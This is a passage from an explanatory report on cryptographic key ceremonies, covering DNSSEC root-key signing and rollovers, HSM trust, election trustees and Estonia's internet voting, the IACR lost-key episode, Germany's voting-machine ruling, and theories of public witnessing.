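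The four signing logs show that IANA prepared for the change to go wrong. Phase C appears to be the state before the new KSK was in the root zone. In phase D, the zone contained both KSKs but was still signed with the old one, and in phase E the new one was used instead. By signing in August for every case, the participants allowed ICANN and Verisign to postpone or reverse the October change without calling the officers back to California.

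The destroyed HSMs were 5W and 6W, and IANA published a certificate for the destruction of their critical components. IANA had also published certificates for 5E and 6E from the April ceremony in Culpeper. In IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026), the file names of those two certificates carry the next day's date, so someone who watched only the broadcast might not have seen the whole process. Destroying an HSM leaves ICANN with fewer copies of the KSK to guard. This differs from the purpose of destroying a Zcash participant's laptop, because ICANN still needs the KSK and keeps it in other devices. The certificates can't show that nobody extracted the key from the destroyed HSMs earlier.

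IANA also published the planned script, the script with the participants' annotations, footage from three audit cameras, a log from the signing computer, and that computer's complete operating system with its hash. Todd's main complaint about Zcash was that outsiders could not establish what was on the disc that every station used. Anyone can download and inspect IANA's operating system, but they still have to confirm from the footage and logs that the computer in the room ran the version with that hash.

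### What each observer can detect

Someone watching the recording can compare the three camera angles with the annotated script and look for a skipped step or an unexplained person. They can also use the public key to verify the new signatures, which Verisign publishes in the DNS. But the video shows only what the cameras cover, and it would look the same if someone had swapped an HSM for a convincing replica with the same label.

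People in the room can ask questions, look beyond the table the cameras point at and notice whether the broadcast leaves anything out. They are better able than viewers to detect a swapped bag or a whispered instruction, but like viewers, they learn what the computer is doing from its screen.

The officers also keep coming back, so each can recognise the bag that holds their card and check that it is in the condition they left it in. They know how often anyone has asked them to use the card. A secret ceremony would need three cards, so its organisers would have to recruit three officers or break into three boxes, whose owners should notice the damage at their next visit.

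The auditor examines both the ceremonies and the period between them. IANA (2026) reported that the audit for the year to 30 November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions in the management of the KSK. Such an audit tests whether an organisation followed its controls. A clean result is useful evidence that staff weren't careless or quietly taking shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the controls were the right ones.

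### The inside of the HSM

None of these observers can see what happens inside an HSM. The device has to be opaque, because witnesses who could watch it use the key could also steal the key. They therefore rely on the manufacturer in two ways.

The HSM generates the key from its own random numbers. A manufacturer or saboteur who could predict those numbers could generate an identical key elsewhere. The disc that Zcash's participants shared posed a similar risk. No one has produced evidence that the numbers from ICANN's devices are predictable.

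The HSM could also leak the key later, through its signatures. The root now uses RSA signatures, and the scheme allows only one valid signature for each message, so the HSM can't hide anything in a valid signature. But ICANN plans to move to a different scheme, ECDSA. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reports that ICANN wants to generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029.

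In ECDSA, the device picks a fresh secret number k for every signature. If d is the private key, z is the hash of the message and r is a public number computed from k, the other half of the signature is

s = (z + rd) / k

Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to get the private key, d = (sk − z) / r. For example, working modulo 11 again, suppose d is 5, k is 3, z is 4 and r is 2. Then s is 14/3, which equals 1 because 14 is 3 modulo 11. Someone who knows k can compute (1 × 3 − 4) / 2, which is −1/2. Since −1 is 10 modulo 11, this equals 10/2, so d is 5.

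A rigged HSM could generate values of k that only its designer could predict. Every signature would verify, but the designer could compute the private key from any signature published in the DNS. A standard remedy is to compute k from the private key and the message by a fixed formula. But outsiders can't confirm that an HSM uses this formula, because they would need the private key to repeat the calculation. They could have it sign the same message twice and check that the signatures match, but this would not catch a device that used a different, secret formula.

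ECDSA has practical advantages, including much shorter keys and signatures, and this risk is not sufficient reason to avoid it. But the risk means relying parties will have to trust the HSM's maker at every signing as well as when the key is generated. IANA has scheduled the new key for 30 April 2027, at a ceremony that will also introduce six new HSMs.

### Remote volunteers and an unused key

*The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that ICANN had to replace in-person ceremonies with remote attendance during the coronavirus pandemic, and that normal ceremonies resumed only in 2022. Duane Wessels works for Verisign and Roy Arends for ICANN.

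A smartcard can't activate an HSM over a video link, so if the officers were at home, someone else in the building had to handle their cards, with or without their consent. The remote officers could still watch and object, but the three-card rule no longer guaranteed that three independent people were at the machine. The arrangement was probably better than letting the signatures run out, which would have stopped resolvers that check DNSSEC from accepting anything in the root. But it shows that in an emergency ICANN can relax the rule that volunteers attend in person, because the HSM enforces only the number of cards. The run of exception-free audits includes this period, so a clean audit report doesn't guarantee that the volunteers were in the room.

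A different problem made ICANN abandon a key, KSK-2023, before it went into use. In April 2023, the participants in Ceremony 49 generated it as a successor to the existing KSK, and in July they copied it to the other site. Root.cz's *V neděli 11. října proběhne rotace klíče kořenové zóny, zkontrolujte resolvery* (2026) reports that news then came that the manufacturer would stop making and supporting the HSM that held it, the AEP Keyper. ICANN chose a replacement from another company, Thales, but could not move the new key into it.

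The feature that makes an HSM secure caused this failure. The device does not release its key, which protects the key from thieves but also ties the owner to one supplier. Witnesses could have confirmed that everyone followed the script at Ceremony 49, but the key would still have been useless a few months later. ICANN generated a replacement, KSK-2024, at Ceremony 53 in April 2024. Because ICANN has had to use two kinds of HSM during the transition, the officers have needed new credentials and the ceremonies have taken somewhat longer.

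### Changing the trust anchor

A ceremony's results mainly have to reach the people who rely on them when the key changes. *Rotación 2026 de la llave raíz del DNS* (Salgado, 2026), a talk by a serving cryptographic officer, gives a cryptographic reason for changing the KSK, that a long-lived key allows attackers more time, and an operational one, that an organisation that never replaces its key may find it can't do so in an emergency. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) puts the key's intended lifetime at five years, but KSK-2017 signed for exactly eight.

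Millions of people depend on resolvers whose administrators have never watched a ceremony, so most of these machines add new keys automatically. Under RFC 5011, when a new KSK signed by the current one appears in the root zone, a resolver waits 30 days and then adds the key to its trust anchors if it is still there. The delay gives ICANN time to notice and respond if a thief uses a stolen KSK to introduce a key of their own. The resolver accepts the new key because it was signed with the current one, whether or not anybody witnessed the new key's creation.

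Someone setting up a new resolver has no earlier observations to rely on. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* provides a file of trust anchors, with a signature that users can check against certificates from ICANN's own certificate authority. This protects the file from tampering in transit, but a newcomer must still trust ICANN about which key is genuine. The ceremony recordings offer a partly independent check, since a viewer can compare the public key in the file with the one generated on camera.

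ICANN first planned to change the KSK in October 2017. Verisign and ICANN were monitoring signals that some resolvers send to the root servers to list the keys they trust. Wessels and Arends recall that the signals were noisy. Some resolvers listed keys that the root had never used, and others seemed to have the new key one day and only the old one the next, perhaps because several machines shared an address. ICANN postponed the change for a year, studied the data, and contacted software developers and resolver operators who had not updated.

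The signals had another weakness, which better analysis could not fix. They could be used to count the machines that sent them, but not the users a bad key change would harm. One resolver may serve a single household or millions of people. APNIC Labs, the research arm of APNIC, made this point in its analysis of the 2018 change and wanted more data before accepting that there had been no significant outage.

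The change took place on 11 October 2018, and ICANN said it had heard of only two internet providers with outages that might have been connected. The trouble came in January 2019, when the root zone marked the old key as revoked, which tells resolvers to stop trusting it. Everyone had expected this step to be "a non-event", according to CircleID's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019), but some resolvers responded by requesting the root's keys over and over.

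| Period | Requests for the root's keys at Verisign's root servers, per day |
|---|---|
| Just before the change in October 2018 | About 15 million |
| After the change | About 75 million |
| 21 March 2019, with the revoked key still in the zone | About 1.15 billion |

By then the requests made up nearly 7 percent of the traffic at those servers and were still increasing. On 22 March, Verisign and ICANN removed the revoked key on schedule, and the requests began to fall, though nobody fully understood the cause at the time.

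The servers kept working, so the episode did little damage. But no amount of care in El Segundo or Culpeper could have prevented it, because it came from software on other people's machines. Ellison's rule that nothing is out-of-band implies that the people and machines that receive a new key are part of the ceremony's security, even though no witness sees them.

### October 2026

There were fewer surprises before the second change. After about 500 days in the root zone, KSK-2024 had reached more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their keys, and the adoption curve closely resembled the first one. In *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, Arends (2026) told network operators in Finland that the change was planned and routine, and that their job was to make sure their resolvers adopted the new key.

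An administrator could check this with two lookups. The first is for "root-key-sentinel-is-ta-38696", where the number identifies KSK-2024. A resolver that has the new key and supports the test should reply as normal that no such name exists. The second lookup replaces "is" with "not", and the same resolver should return an error. Any other pair of answers means that the resolver lacks the key, does not check DNSSEC or does not support the test.

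According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, the new key came into use at 14:00 UTC on Sunday 11 October. Four days later, ICANN announced the change had gone as planned. It also said it had received reports of affected systems and was assessing whether the change was the cause.

Domain Brief found two such reports in public forums. In one, an administrator wrote that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older with DNSSEC checking turned on had been unable to look up signed domains since that Sunday, and that emails were stuck. In the other, the owner of an ASUS router said its built-in software had only the old key. By Tuesday morning, nobody had reported a problem on the main mailing list for DNS operators. Problems could still have appeared later, because resolvers may keep the old list of keys for up to two days, and Google's public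 resolver was still giving it out on Monday.

This evidence supports ICANN's claim that there was no large failure. If a major provider had missed the change, millions of people would have lost access to most websites, which would have been hard to miss. Small failures are much harder to count, because a person whose router stops working may blame the provider, and an administrator may turn off DNSSEC checking to restore email without telling ICANN.

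The old key remains in the zone until its revocation, due on 11 January 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) records that the participants completed the necessary signing in Culpeper on 12 November. They again signed four versions. The main one moves from phase E to phase F, in which the old key is revoked. Another stays in phase E, which delays the revocation, and a third allows a return to the old key.

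The fourth is a "back-out" that moves forward, from phase F to phase G, probably because revocation can't be undone. A resolver that has seen the revocation discards the old key for good. If the revoked key causes another flood of requests, ICANN can remove it early. Removing the revoked key ended the flood in 2019.

IANA plans to delete KSK-2017 on 29 April 2027. No one will be able to prove that every copy is gone, which is also the central problem with a trusted setup. Revocation should make any surviving copy useless, but about 3.5 percent of the resolvers that report their keys still list KSK-2010, which ICANN revoked in 2019. Anyone who had kept that key and could intercept those resolvers' traffic might still be able to make them accept forged DNS records.

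### What the volunteers can refuse

The cryptographic officers could block use of the KSK by refusing to attend ceremonies. Any three of the seven officers at a site can activate an HSM, so five would have to refuse. IANA could then turn to the other site, which has its own seven officers, so blocking both sites would take at least ten of the fourteen.

If the officers had boycotted Ceremony 62, ICANN would have had about seven weeks to persuade them, replace them or force open the boxes that hold their cards, because the ceremony took place 50 days before the quarter it covered. If ICANN had done none of these, the signatures on the ZSK would have expired and resolvers that check DNSSEC would have rejected the whole root zone. That would first hurt the users the officers are meant to protect, so a boycott is credible only in response to something worse than a global failure of DNSSEC.

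The officers also can't use their position to object to a particular change in the root. The signing request contains keys, not the list of endings, so they never see what Verisign will sign with those keys. If an American court ordered the removal of a country's ending mid-quarter, Verisign could comply the same day with a ZSK the officers had already helped to authorise. The officers could protest by refusing to attend the next ceremony, but that would endanger every other country's ending too.

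Even for the KSK, the officers don't control what happens after they leave. At Ceremony 62, they helped produce signatures both for changing the key in October and for keeping the old one. ICANN and Verisign decided later which to publish.

The officers' presence is a much stronger safeguard against secret misuse. An intelligence agency that wanted to forge root data could ask ICANN to sign an extra ZSK that the agency controlled. To do this secretly at a normal ceremony, ICANN's staff would have to hide it from three officers, Verisign's representative, an auditor and the cameras. Any one of these people could expose it by noticing and speaking up. An officer who lives outside the United States might also be harder for an American court to silence, although the safes and the staff would still be under its jurisdiction.

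This protection depends on the officers' independence from ICANN, which runs the ceremonies where new officers take over. Between November 2023 and November 2025, five of the fourteen posts changed hands. Regular turnover makes it harder for officers to become complacent or collude. It also gives ICANN opportunities to replace difficult officers, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

Outsiders influence larger decisions about the KSK through ordinary public consultation. When ICANN proposed moving to ECDSA, it invited comments from 3 February to 6 April 2026. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) counts 12 submissions, ranging from broad support to technical concerns, including a late one from ICANN's security advisory committee. Domain Brief reports that ICANN intends to carry out the proposal unchanged. ICANN will therefore have chosen the new key's algorithm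 before April 2027, when the officers will be able to watch the HSMs generate the key and refuse to take part if something looks wrong.

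## Key ceremonies in elections

Election authorities that use cryptography create and use their keys in front of a large public, most of whom cannot check the mathematics. Part of that public is hostile, because voters want a particular result and the losing side has a reason to look for faults in the procedure. By contrast, few people care which signatures a DNSSEC ceremony produces, as long as the internet keeps working.

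In an online election, the voter's computer encrypts the ballot to keep it secret from the staff who run the servers. After voting closes, someone needs a key to decrypt enough to announce a result. Anyone with that key can usually also decrypt one person's ballot, or see the running totals while people are still voting, so many election authorities divide the key among several people, called trustees.

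### From key to tally

Helios, an online voting system popular with associations, lets trustees decrypt a total without anyone decrypting any individual ballot. Suppose the trustees are Ada, Ben and Cleo, and the multipliers again wrap around at 11. Their computers choose the private numbers 2, 3 and 4 and publish 2G, 3G and 4G. Anyone can add these points to get the election's public key, 9G. The matching private key is 9, but no computer ever holds it.

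A voter answers yes (1) or no (0). The voter's computer picks a random number r and sends two points. The first is rG, and the second is the vote times G plus r times the public key. For a yes vote with r = 2, the second point is 1G + 2 × 9G = 19G, which is 8G.

| Voter | Vote | r | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 1 | 2 | 2G | 8G |
| Yasmin | 0 | 5 | 5G | 1G |
| Zoe | 1 | 3 | 3G | 6G |
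| Sum | | | 10G | 4G |

Anyone can add up the columns. Each trustee then multiplies 10G by their private number to produce a decryption share. Ada gets 9G, Ben gets 8G and Cleo gets 7G, which add up to 2G. Subtracting this from 4G leaves 2G, so there were two yes votes.

If Cleo loses her number, Ada and Ben can only compute 4G − 9G − 8G = 9G. This is the tally plus Cleo's missing share, and it is consistent with any result from zero to three yes votes. On a real curve, nobody could recover her number from 4G.

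Two kinds of zero-knowledge proof guard against a false total. Voters prove that they encrypted a 0 or a 1, since a cheat could otherwise encrypt 500. Trustees prove that they used the private numbers behind their published keys. Even if all three trustees collude, they can't announce a false total without failing a check that anyone can run. They could still read every ballot, so the secrecy of the vote depends on them.

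### Twenty hours of video

Estonia's count had no such proofs in October 2013, when four researchers watched its local elections as accredited observers. *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (Halderman, Hursti and colleagues, 2014) describes a process modelled on postal voting. The voter's computer encrypted the vote with the election's public key, and the voter signed the encrypted vote with a national identity card. After voting closed, staff removed the signatures and carried the anonymous votes on a DVD to a counting server that had no network connection. An HSM attached to the server held the private key and decrypted the votes.

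Estonians cast 133,808 votes online, about a fifth of the total. In a conference paper a year later, the same team (Springall, Finkenauer et al., 2014) put the share of ballots cast online at more than 30 percent.

The counting server's total became the election result, so the authorities had to convince people that staff had set up and run the machines properly. They configured the servers in a public ceremony a week before the election. They also admitted observers, published written procedures and most of the server code, and posted nearly 20 hours of video. Halderman and colleagues reviewed all of it.

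The videos of the setup showed election workers downloading software over an unencrypted connection, which an attacker on the network could have used to substitute a different program. When they downloaded the program they needed to verify the election software, they turned off the check that the site was genuine. They typed server passwords and the PINs of their own identity cards in view of the camera. They also prepared the voting program for the public on a computer with shortcuts to a poker site and a file-sharing program, and malware on that computer could have spread to voters' computers.

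The observers saw further security lapses in person. The rules required two operators for updates and backups, but on 14 October one person did both alone. Staff carried unencrypted backups in their own backpacks. When a server displayed a message that its drives had changed, which can be a sign of tampering, staff bypassed it. After the votes were decrypted, the counting server could not write the results to a DVD, so an official used a personal USB stick to move them to a laptop connected to the internet, despite a protest from a member of the audience.

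Anyone might have noticed the poker shortcut, but it takes training to recognise the danger in an unencrypted download and to know which steps the written procedures required. The recordings supported a real check because trained people who did not work for the organisers watched them closely. An auditor whom the election committee had hired from a large consulting firm also reported shortcomings, but he was there mainly to observe and lacked the access to confirm that the system was secure.

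Recording also had drawbacks and gaps. The videos the committee published revealed the passwords. Often one camera covered several screens, and on 14 October it was pointing at the wrong one when a server displayed an error. The operator quickly cleared the message, and only the observers in the room knew it had appeared.

### The same video with a false result

Halderman and colleagues built a copy of the system in their laboratory and rigged a mock election on it to find out how much assurance a recording with no visible lapses would have given. They followed the procedures in the official videos step by step. They had no Estonian HSM or identity cards, so they simulated both in software and made sure that their attacks did not depend on weaknesses in either.

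The researchers first altered the disc that installed Linux on every server, before the point where the official videos start, and padded it to its original size. During setup, workers compare the disc's hash with the published one, so the researchers also planted malware on the computer that ran this comparison to make it display the genuine disc's hash.

The altered Linux behaved normally until it detected that it was running on the counting server. Then, after the HSM decrypted each vote, it replaced the vote with one for the attacker's candidate. The HSM worked correctly and never released its key. The attack took less than two weeks of one person's work, and the team published videos of it that match the official ones step by step.

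A recording can therefore prove that staff were careless, but not that the machines worked correctly. This applies to any ceremony in which the camera films a screen and the computer behind it checks itself. In Estonia, this limitation also undermined the best argument for the HSM. The HSM protected the key from theft, but an attacker could change the result without the key.

### The authorities' reply

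According to Postimees' *Electoral committee*, the National Electoral Committee rejected the findings and claimed that online voting could be more secure than paper. It said Estonia had used the system in six elections without any incident that affected the outcome. In *Our response to the National Election Committee's statement*, the researchers answered that the committee could not prove this, because a well-resourced attacker could have stolen votes without leaving a trace. They had no evidence, however, that anyone had altered a vote in a real election. Zcash's developers were similarly unable to prove that no one had counterfeited coins.

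ERR News' *Government Calls Group's Criticism of National E-Voting System Unfair* reports that government representatives called the criticism unconstructive and possibly malicious, and described the researchers as relatively little known. Jason Kitcat, one of the observers, met committee members shortly before the European Parliament election of May 2014. Kitcat (2014) recalls that they confirmed they would go ahead and could think of no circumstances in which they would not. If so, no finding by an observer, however serious, could have stopped the vote. Root key ceremonies, by contrast, have a rule that a failed check halts the proceedings.

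In 2017, Estonia introduced a new version of the system that splits the decryption key among several holders and produces a mathematical proof that the votes were decrypted correctly. Auditors can check that proof without trusting the counting server, so the new version addresses the attack that Halderman and colleagues demonstrated.

Disputes over who gets to check the elections have continued. In November 2023, an observer wrote on gafgaf.infoaed.ee (2023) that attempts to scrutinise the counting were systematically failing and that observers had sent parliament five demands for meaningful access. In June 2025, Märt Põder asked the electoral committee to have the State Electoral Office correct a statement he considered false about the audit of the 2023 election. The committee declined to examine the complaint because a comment on a website is not an act under election law, and it did not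 address whether the statement was true. The Supreme Court of Estonia then ruled against him.

International observers have been more favourable. OSCE's *Estonia 2023 parliamentary elections* describes an efficient process and continuing high trust in the internet vote. The full report by ODIHR, the OSCE's election-monitoring office, adds that some parties' unsubstantiated claims of fraud during the campaign damaged many voters' trust, and that the choice between paper and internet voting had begun to follow party lines. It also criticises the authorities for explaining too little about when the internet results would come out, after they added new features to the system.

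Some of the doubts have a technical basis. ERR News' *Research at TalTech raises questions about e-voting* quotes Mihhail Kõlvart, leader of the opposition Center Party, as saying that university researchers had found ways officials might link voters to their ballots or add extra ones. His party had opposed the system for years, so his summary is not a neutral account of the research. But a correct proof of decryption would not rule out the risks he describes, since it shows only that the software correctly decrypted the ballots it received.

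### One lost key out of three

In autumn 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used Helios to elect three directors and four officers. The IACR's members include many of the people who invented the methods used in the ceremonies this report covers. Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to Daily Friend's *Human fumble foxes crypto fiends* (2025), which relayed a BBC report.

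The election committee's three members were the trustees, and Helios needed a decryption share from each. On 21 November, IACR (2025) announced that one trustee had irretrievably lost his private key, "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two had supplied their shares, but the result could not be decrypted without the third. The association voided the election and scheduled a new one for 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and voter list.

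IACR said it required all three shares so that no two trustees could collude to find out the result or read individual votes. Heise's *WTF* remarks that these professional cryptographers had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The association's rules do not appear to have required all three shares. IACR's *Bylaws of the International Association For Cryptologic Research* (2025), a version put forward for approval that October, call for an election committee of at least three and for two independent people to verify the tally, but do not mention keys.

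A rough calculation shows the drawback of the choice. Suppose each trustee has a 2 percent chance of losing their key and a 2 percent chance of being willing to collude, all independently.

| Shares needed | Chance the result is lost | Chance that colluding trustees can read votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |

With these invented figures, requiring all three shares instead of two makes collusion about 150 times less likely but losing the result about 50 times more likely. An association that votes every year would then lose a result about once every 17 years.

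That might still be a reasonable choice. A lost result is obvious and the organisers can hold the vote again, but two trustees might read the ballots without anyone ever noticing, and the voters can't get their secrecy back. For IACR, a rerun meant only a month's delay and a second round of emails, but it left little room for another mistake, because the bylaws tie terms of office to the calendar year and the new vote would close 11 days before the old terms ended. In a national election, a rerun could leave a country without a new parliament, and voters who had since learned more about the candidates might choose differently.

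The requirement also gives each trustee a veto. Once Ada and Ben have published their shares, Cleo can add her own in private and see the result before anyone else. If she dislikes it, she can claim to have lost her key. There is no evidence that anything like this happened at IACR, but outsiders could not have ruled it out from the record. The association directed members to a public page that listed the trustees who had uploaded their shares. Members could see there that one was missing, but not why. A trustee can't prove that a key is gone, for the same reason that a contributor to a trusted setup can't.

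For the new election, IACR adopted a two-of-three threshold, so that a single lost key or uncooperative trustee could not block the result, and promised the trustees a written procedure. ICANN's root key arrangements already allowed for absent cardholders in a similar way. However, any two trustees can now read votes, which makes the choice of trustees more important. Moti Yung, who had lost his key, resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. Abdalla was the association's president, a post that IACR had listed among those the election would fill. There is no evidence that he would have misused his share, but a cautious organiser might have picked someone whose post was not up for election.

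### The German test

IACR's members could understand what had gone wrong, but most voters in a national election could not follow an explanation of decryption shares. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has held that voters should not need specialist knowledge to check an election.

In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes only in electronic memory. They displayed a message to each voter that the vote had been registered, and printed the totals at the end of the day. Two voters challenged the election, and the Federal Constitutional Court decided the case on 3 March 2009.

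The judges derived a principle from the constitution that elections must be public, so that anyone can examine every essential step unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception. If a state uses electronic voting machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and of establishing the result "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The Nedap machines did not allow this, and the regulation that had permitted them was unconstitutional.

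A federal institute had examined sample machines before the government approved them. The court held that neither official testing nor other technical and organisational precautions could make up for citizens' inability to check for themselves. It still let the 2005 result stand, because nobody had shown that the machines had malfunctioned or been manipulated. An election can therefore fall short of the German standard even if the votes were counted correctly.

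The case did not involve trustees or encrypted ballots, but the test is general enough to apply to them.

| Step | What a citizen can see | What takes expertise to check |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees create the key | The right people are present and follow the script | Their software chose unpredictable numbers and kept no copies |
| Voters encrypt their ballots | Their own ballot is on the public list | It contains the vote they chose |
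| Software adds up the ballots | The number of ballots is plausible | The encrypted total is correct |
| Trustees decrypt the total | Each trustee supplies a share | The proofs attached to the shares are valid |

A defender could argue that creating the key is not essential to establishing the result, because it mainly protects secrecy. This seems right for a system like Helios, but the argument doesn't apply to the other three rows. A citizen watching the ceremony can learn very little about whether the total is correct, and the checks that do establish this are all in the right-hand column.

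Estonia's phone app is meant to let voters without expertise check that the server received the vote they intended to cast. In 2013, the voting program displayed a QR code containing the random number used to encrypt the vote. The app scanned the code, fetched the encrypted vote from the server, encrypted each candidate's name with the same random number and displayed the name whose encrypted form matched the vote. But voters could use the app only for the first 30 minutes after voting. Halderman and colleagues wrote malware that waited until that time had passed, then secretly cast a replacement vote. They also built a fake version of the app that displayed whichever name the voter expected.

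The app therefore meets the German test's requirement that citizens need no special knowledge, but it isn't reliable enough to pass. Proofs of correct decryption are reliable, but citizens need special knowledge to check them. Combining the two doesn't pass the test either, because voters who trust the name on their phone still have to rely on experts to confirm the total.

The judges left room for electronic voting if the machines also produce a separate record that citizens can check, such as a slip of paper. A key ceremony could be part of such an election, since people could count the slips if they doubted the decrypted total. The slips would then justify the result, and the ceremony would mainly protect secrecy.

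### Experts in other fields

One objection is that people already rely on experts in many other areas. Passengers board aircraft that engineers have certified, and juries convict people on DNA evidence that no juror could analyse. Experts from rival parties could all check the same decryption proofs, and one honest expert would be enough to expose a false total. In a hand count, each citizen can watch only one polling station, and tired counters make mistakes. A mathematical check might well catch more errors than thousands of amateurs would.

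The court gave two main reasons for treating elections differently. First, elections are the source of parliament's authority and belong to all citizens, so supervising them is also the citizens' task. Second, falsifying a paper election usually takes many helpers in many places, any of whom might be caught, whereas one error or manipulation in software can affect a very large number of votes.

Relying on experts is harder to justify in elections than in aviation or the courts. Aviation regulators and court-appointed scientists ultimately answer to institutions that voters can replace. If people have to trust experts to know whether voters have replaced anyone, those experts are vouching for the process that is supposed to hold them to account. Mistakes by aviation experts are also easier to detect, because badly certified aircraft eventually crash, while a falsified vote total looks just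 like a correct one.

The argument about scale is weaker for elections with proofs. Malware on a single counting server could have changed every internet vote in Estonia in 2013, but under a system with proofs, it would also have to go undetected by everyone who checked the proofs. A court considering such a system today would have to decide whether these checks made up for the citizens' lack of expertise. The German judgment suggests that they would not, although the judges had only seen machines whose results nobody could check.

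The court did accept one large exception. It has allowed postal voting because it lets more people take part, even though postal voters can't watch what happens to their envelopes. A supporter of internet voting could claim the same exception for citizens who live abroad or cannot easily leave home. The exception didn't apply to the Nedap machines because they were used in polling stations, where voters could just as easily have used a pencil.

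## Whether watching a procedure makes people trust it

Germany's judges ruled on what voters are entitled to check, without having to decide whether people who can watch a procedure trust it more. Organisers of ceremonies usually assume so, as do many governments. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (De Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) describes this assumption as a common motive for letting the public see how institutions make decisions.

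Social scientists have offered several explanations of how a performance could lead people to accept something. The four explanations below come from studies of public rituals, air pumps, formal organisations and audits, so applying them to key ceremonies requires some inference.

### Knowing that others are watching

In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) explains public rituals by what people learn about each other from them. He starts from coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part only if others do. In his example, a friend on the pavement invites two colleagues on a crowded bus to get off for a drink. Each would get off only if the other did, so even if both hear the invitation, they may stay on the bus if neither can tell whether the other heard it.

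They lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Eye contact at the moment of the shout would have been enough to create it.

Chwe argues that submitting to an authority is also a coordination problem, because people are more willing to support a ruler if others do. This would explain why monarchs toured their kingdoms in front of crowds, since each spectator saw the others watching and knew that more people would watch further along the route. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz had interpreted these tours through their symbolism, but Chwe objects that symbols alone would affect a small audience as strongly as a large one.

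Suppose Ines and Omar are deciding whether to use a new currency. Each gains 1 if both use it and loses 2 by using it alone. If p is the chance that Omar joins, Ines's expected gain from joining is p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. Both watch a recording of the currency's setup ceremony at home. Each assumes that someone who hasn't watched it won't join, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other has watched it. Neither joins, although both found the recording convincing. If they had watched it together, they could both have joined safely. But this common knowledge wouldn't have guaranteed that they joined, because each would still stay out if they expected the other to.

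Some of what ceremonies produce does need this kind of agreement. Resolvers must all use the same root key, and Ethereum's users must all use the same string. A famous ceremony gives people an obvious key or string to agree on. By publishing the number of contributions, the Ethereum Foundation also told each contributor that many others had taken part, and the commemorative tokens let contributors show each other that they had.

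But people can coordinate on a compromised string as easily as on a sound one. *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (Chwe, 1998) separates the publicity of a practice from its content, and publicity can work against the organiser. Chwe cites the anthropologist Abner Cohen's description of Friday midday prayer in Islam as both a demonstration of allegiance to the political order and an ideal occasion for starting a rebellion. APNIC gives the example of a family gathered around its safe deposit box. Everyone sees that the lid is scratched and that someone has opened the envelope inside, including any relative who might have said nothing after noticing the scratch alone.

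On this account, a ceremony that people watch together should increase acceptance more than the same recording watched alone. A fault that everyone sees at once should also do more harm than one that many people notice separately.

Some experimental evidence supports the importance of publicity. Chwe's *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* describes a study of a soap opera that had an effect when villagers heard it over a loudspeaker or at community meetings. It seemed to work only when each listener knew that others had heard it too. But villagers can talk to their neighbours about a programme, whereas someone watching a root key ceremony online can't see the other viewers and may not know any of them.

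### Witnesses who were not in the room

Chwe emphasizes how many people watch and whether they are aware of each other. Historians of science have paid more attention to who the witnesses are. *Seeing and Believing* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985) describes how the English natural philosopher Robert Boyle persuaded people to accept the results of his air pump, a machine that removed air from a glass globe.

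Boyle held that an experiment seen by one person could not establish a fact. In a murder trial, he argued, one witness can't prove guilt but two usually can, because two testimonies, each only probable, may together amount to "moral certainty". Thomas Sprat, who wrote the Royal Society's history, argued that people who accept two or three witnesses in matters of life and property should be satisfied with sixty or a hundred in matters of knowledge. The Society had witnesses sign a register. For his most important experiments, Boyle named witnesses and gave their qualifications, and Shapin and Schaffer remark that Oxford professors counted as more reliable than Oxfordshire peasants.

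Most people could not attend Boyle's experiments. They could in principle build a pump and repeat them, but more than eight years after the first trials Boyle admitted that few had succeeded. He relied instead on what Shapin, in *Pump and Circumstance*, calls virtual witnessing, which means writing a report with so much circumstantial detail that readers can picture the experiment as if they had been there. Boyle apologised for his long sentences but defended them as necessary. His engravings showed the actual pump, with shadows, and one included a dead mouse inside the glass.

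He also reported failures. He expected two smooth marbles that clung together in air to separate once the pump removed the air around them, but they didn't. Publishing such results reassured beginners whose own experiments went wrong and showed readers that he was not suppressing inconvenient evidence.

IANA's records of its ceremonies resemble Boyle's reports in that the annotated script, serial numbers and footage from three cameras let people who were absent reconstruct the ceremony in detail. If Boyle's methods work for ceremonies too, people should trust a ceremony more when its record is detailed, when they respect its witnesses and when the operator admits mistakes. APNIC similarly advises operators who depart from the usual procedure to document the change and show it. Its example is ICANN's adjustment of the root ceremonies during the pandemic.

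Boyle did not convince the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who denied that the Society's meeting room was a public place. Hobbes also claimed that the globe was always full, so the experiments did not show what Boyle said. Everybody could see the mouse, but the conclusion depended on whether the pump was airtight. Boyle had taken great trouble to seal it, using special cement on the joints and salad oil around the piston. The root key's HSM is open to a similar objection. Witnesses see a signature come out, but a critic can still ask what the device's maker might have hidden inside.

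One advantage of trusted setups over the air pump is that they depend less on testimony. Outsiders can easily rerun the checks on Ethereum's transcript, so they need testimony only about what the contributors did with their secrets.

Shapin and Schaffer explain how Boyle sought his readers' assent, but they don't say how many gave it. Detail can also mislead, as Halderman and colleagues showed when they reproduced Estonia's election videos step by step while rigging the count.

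### Ceremonies that make an organisation look proper

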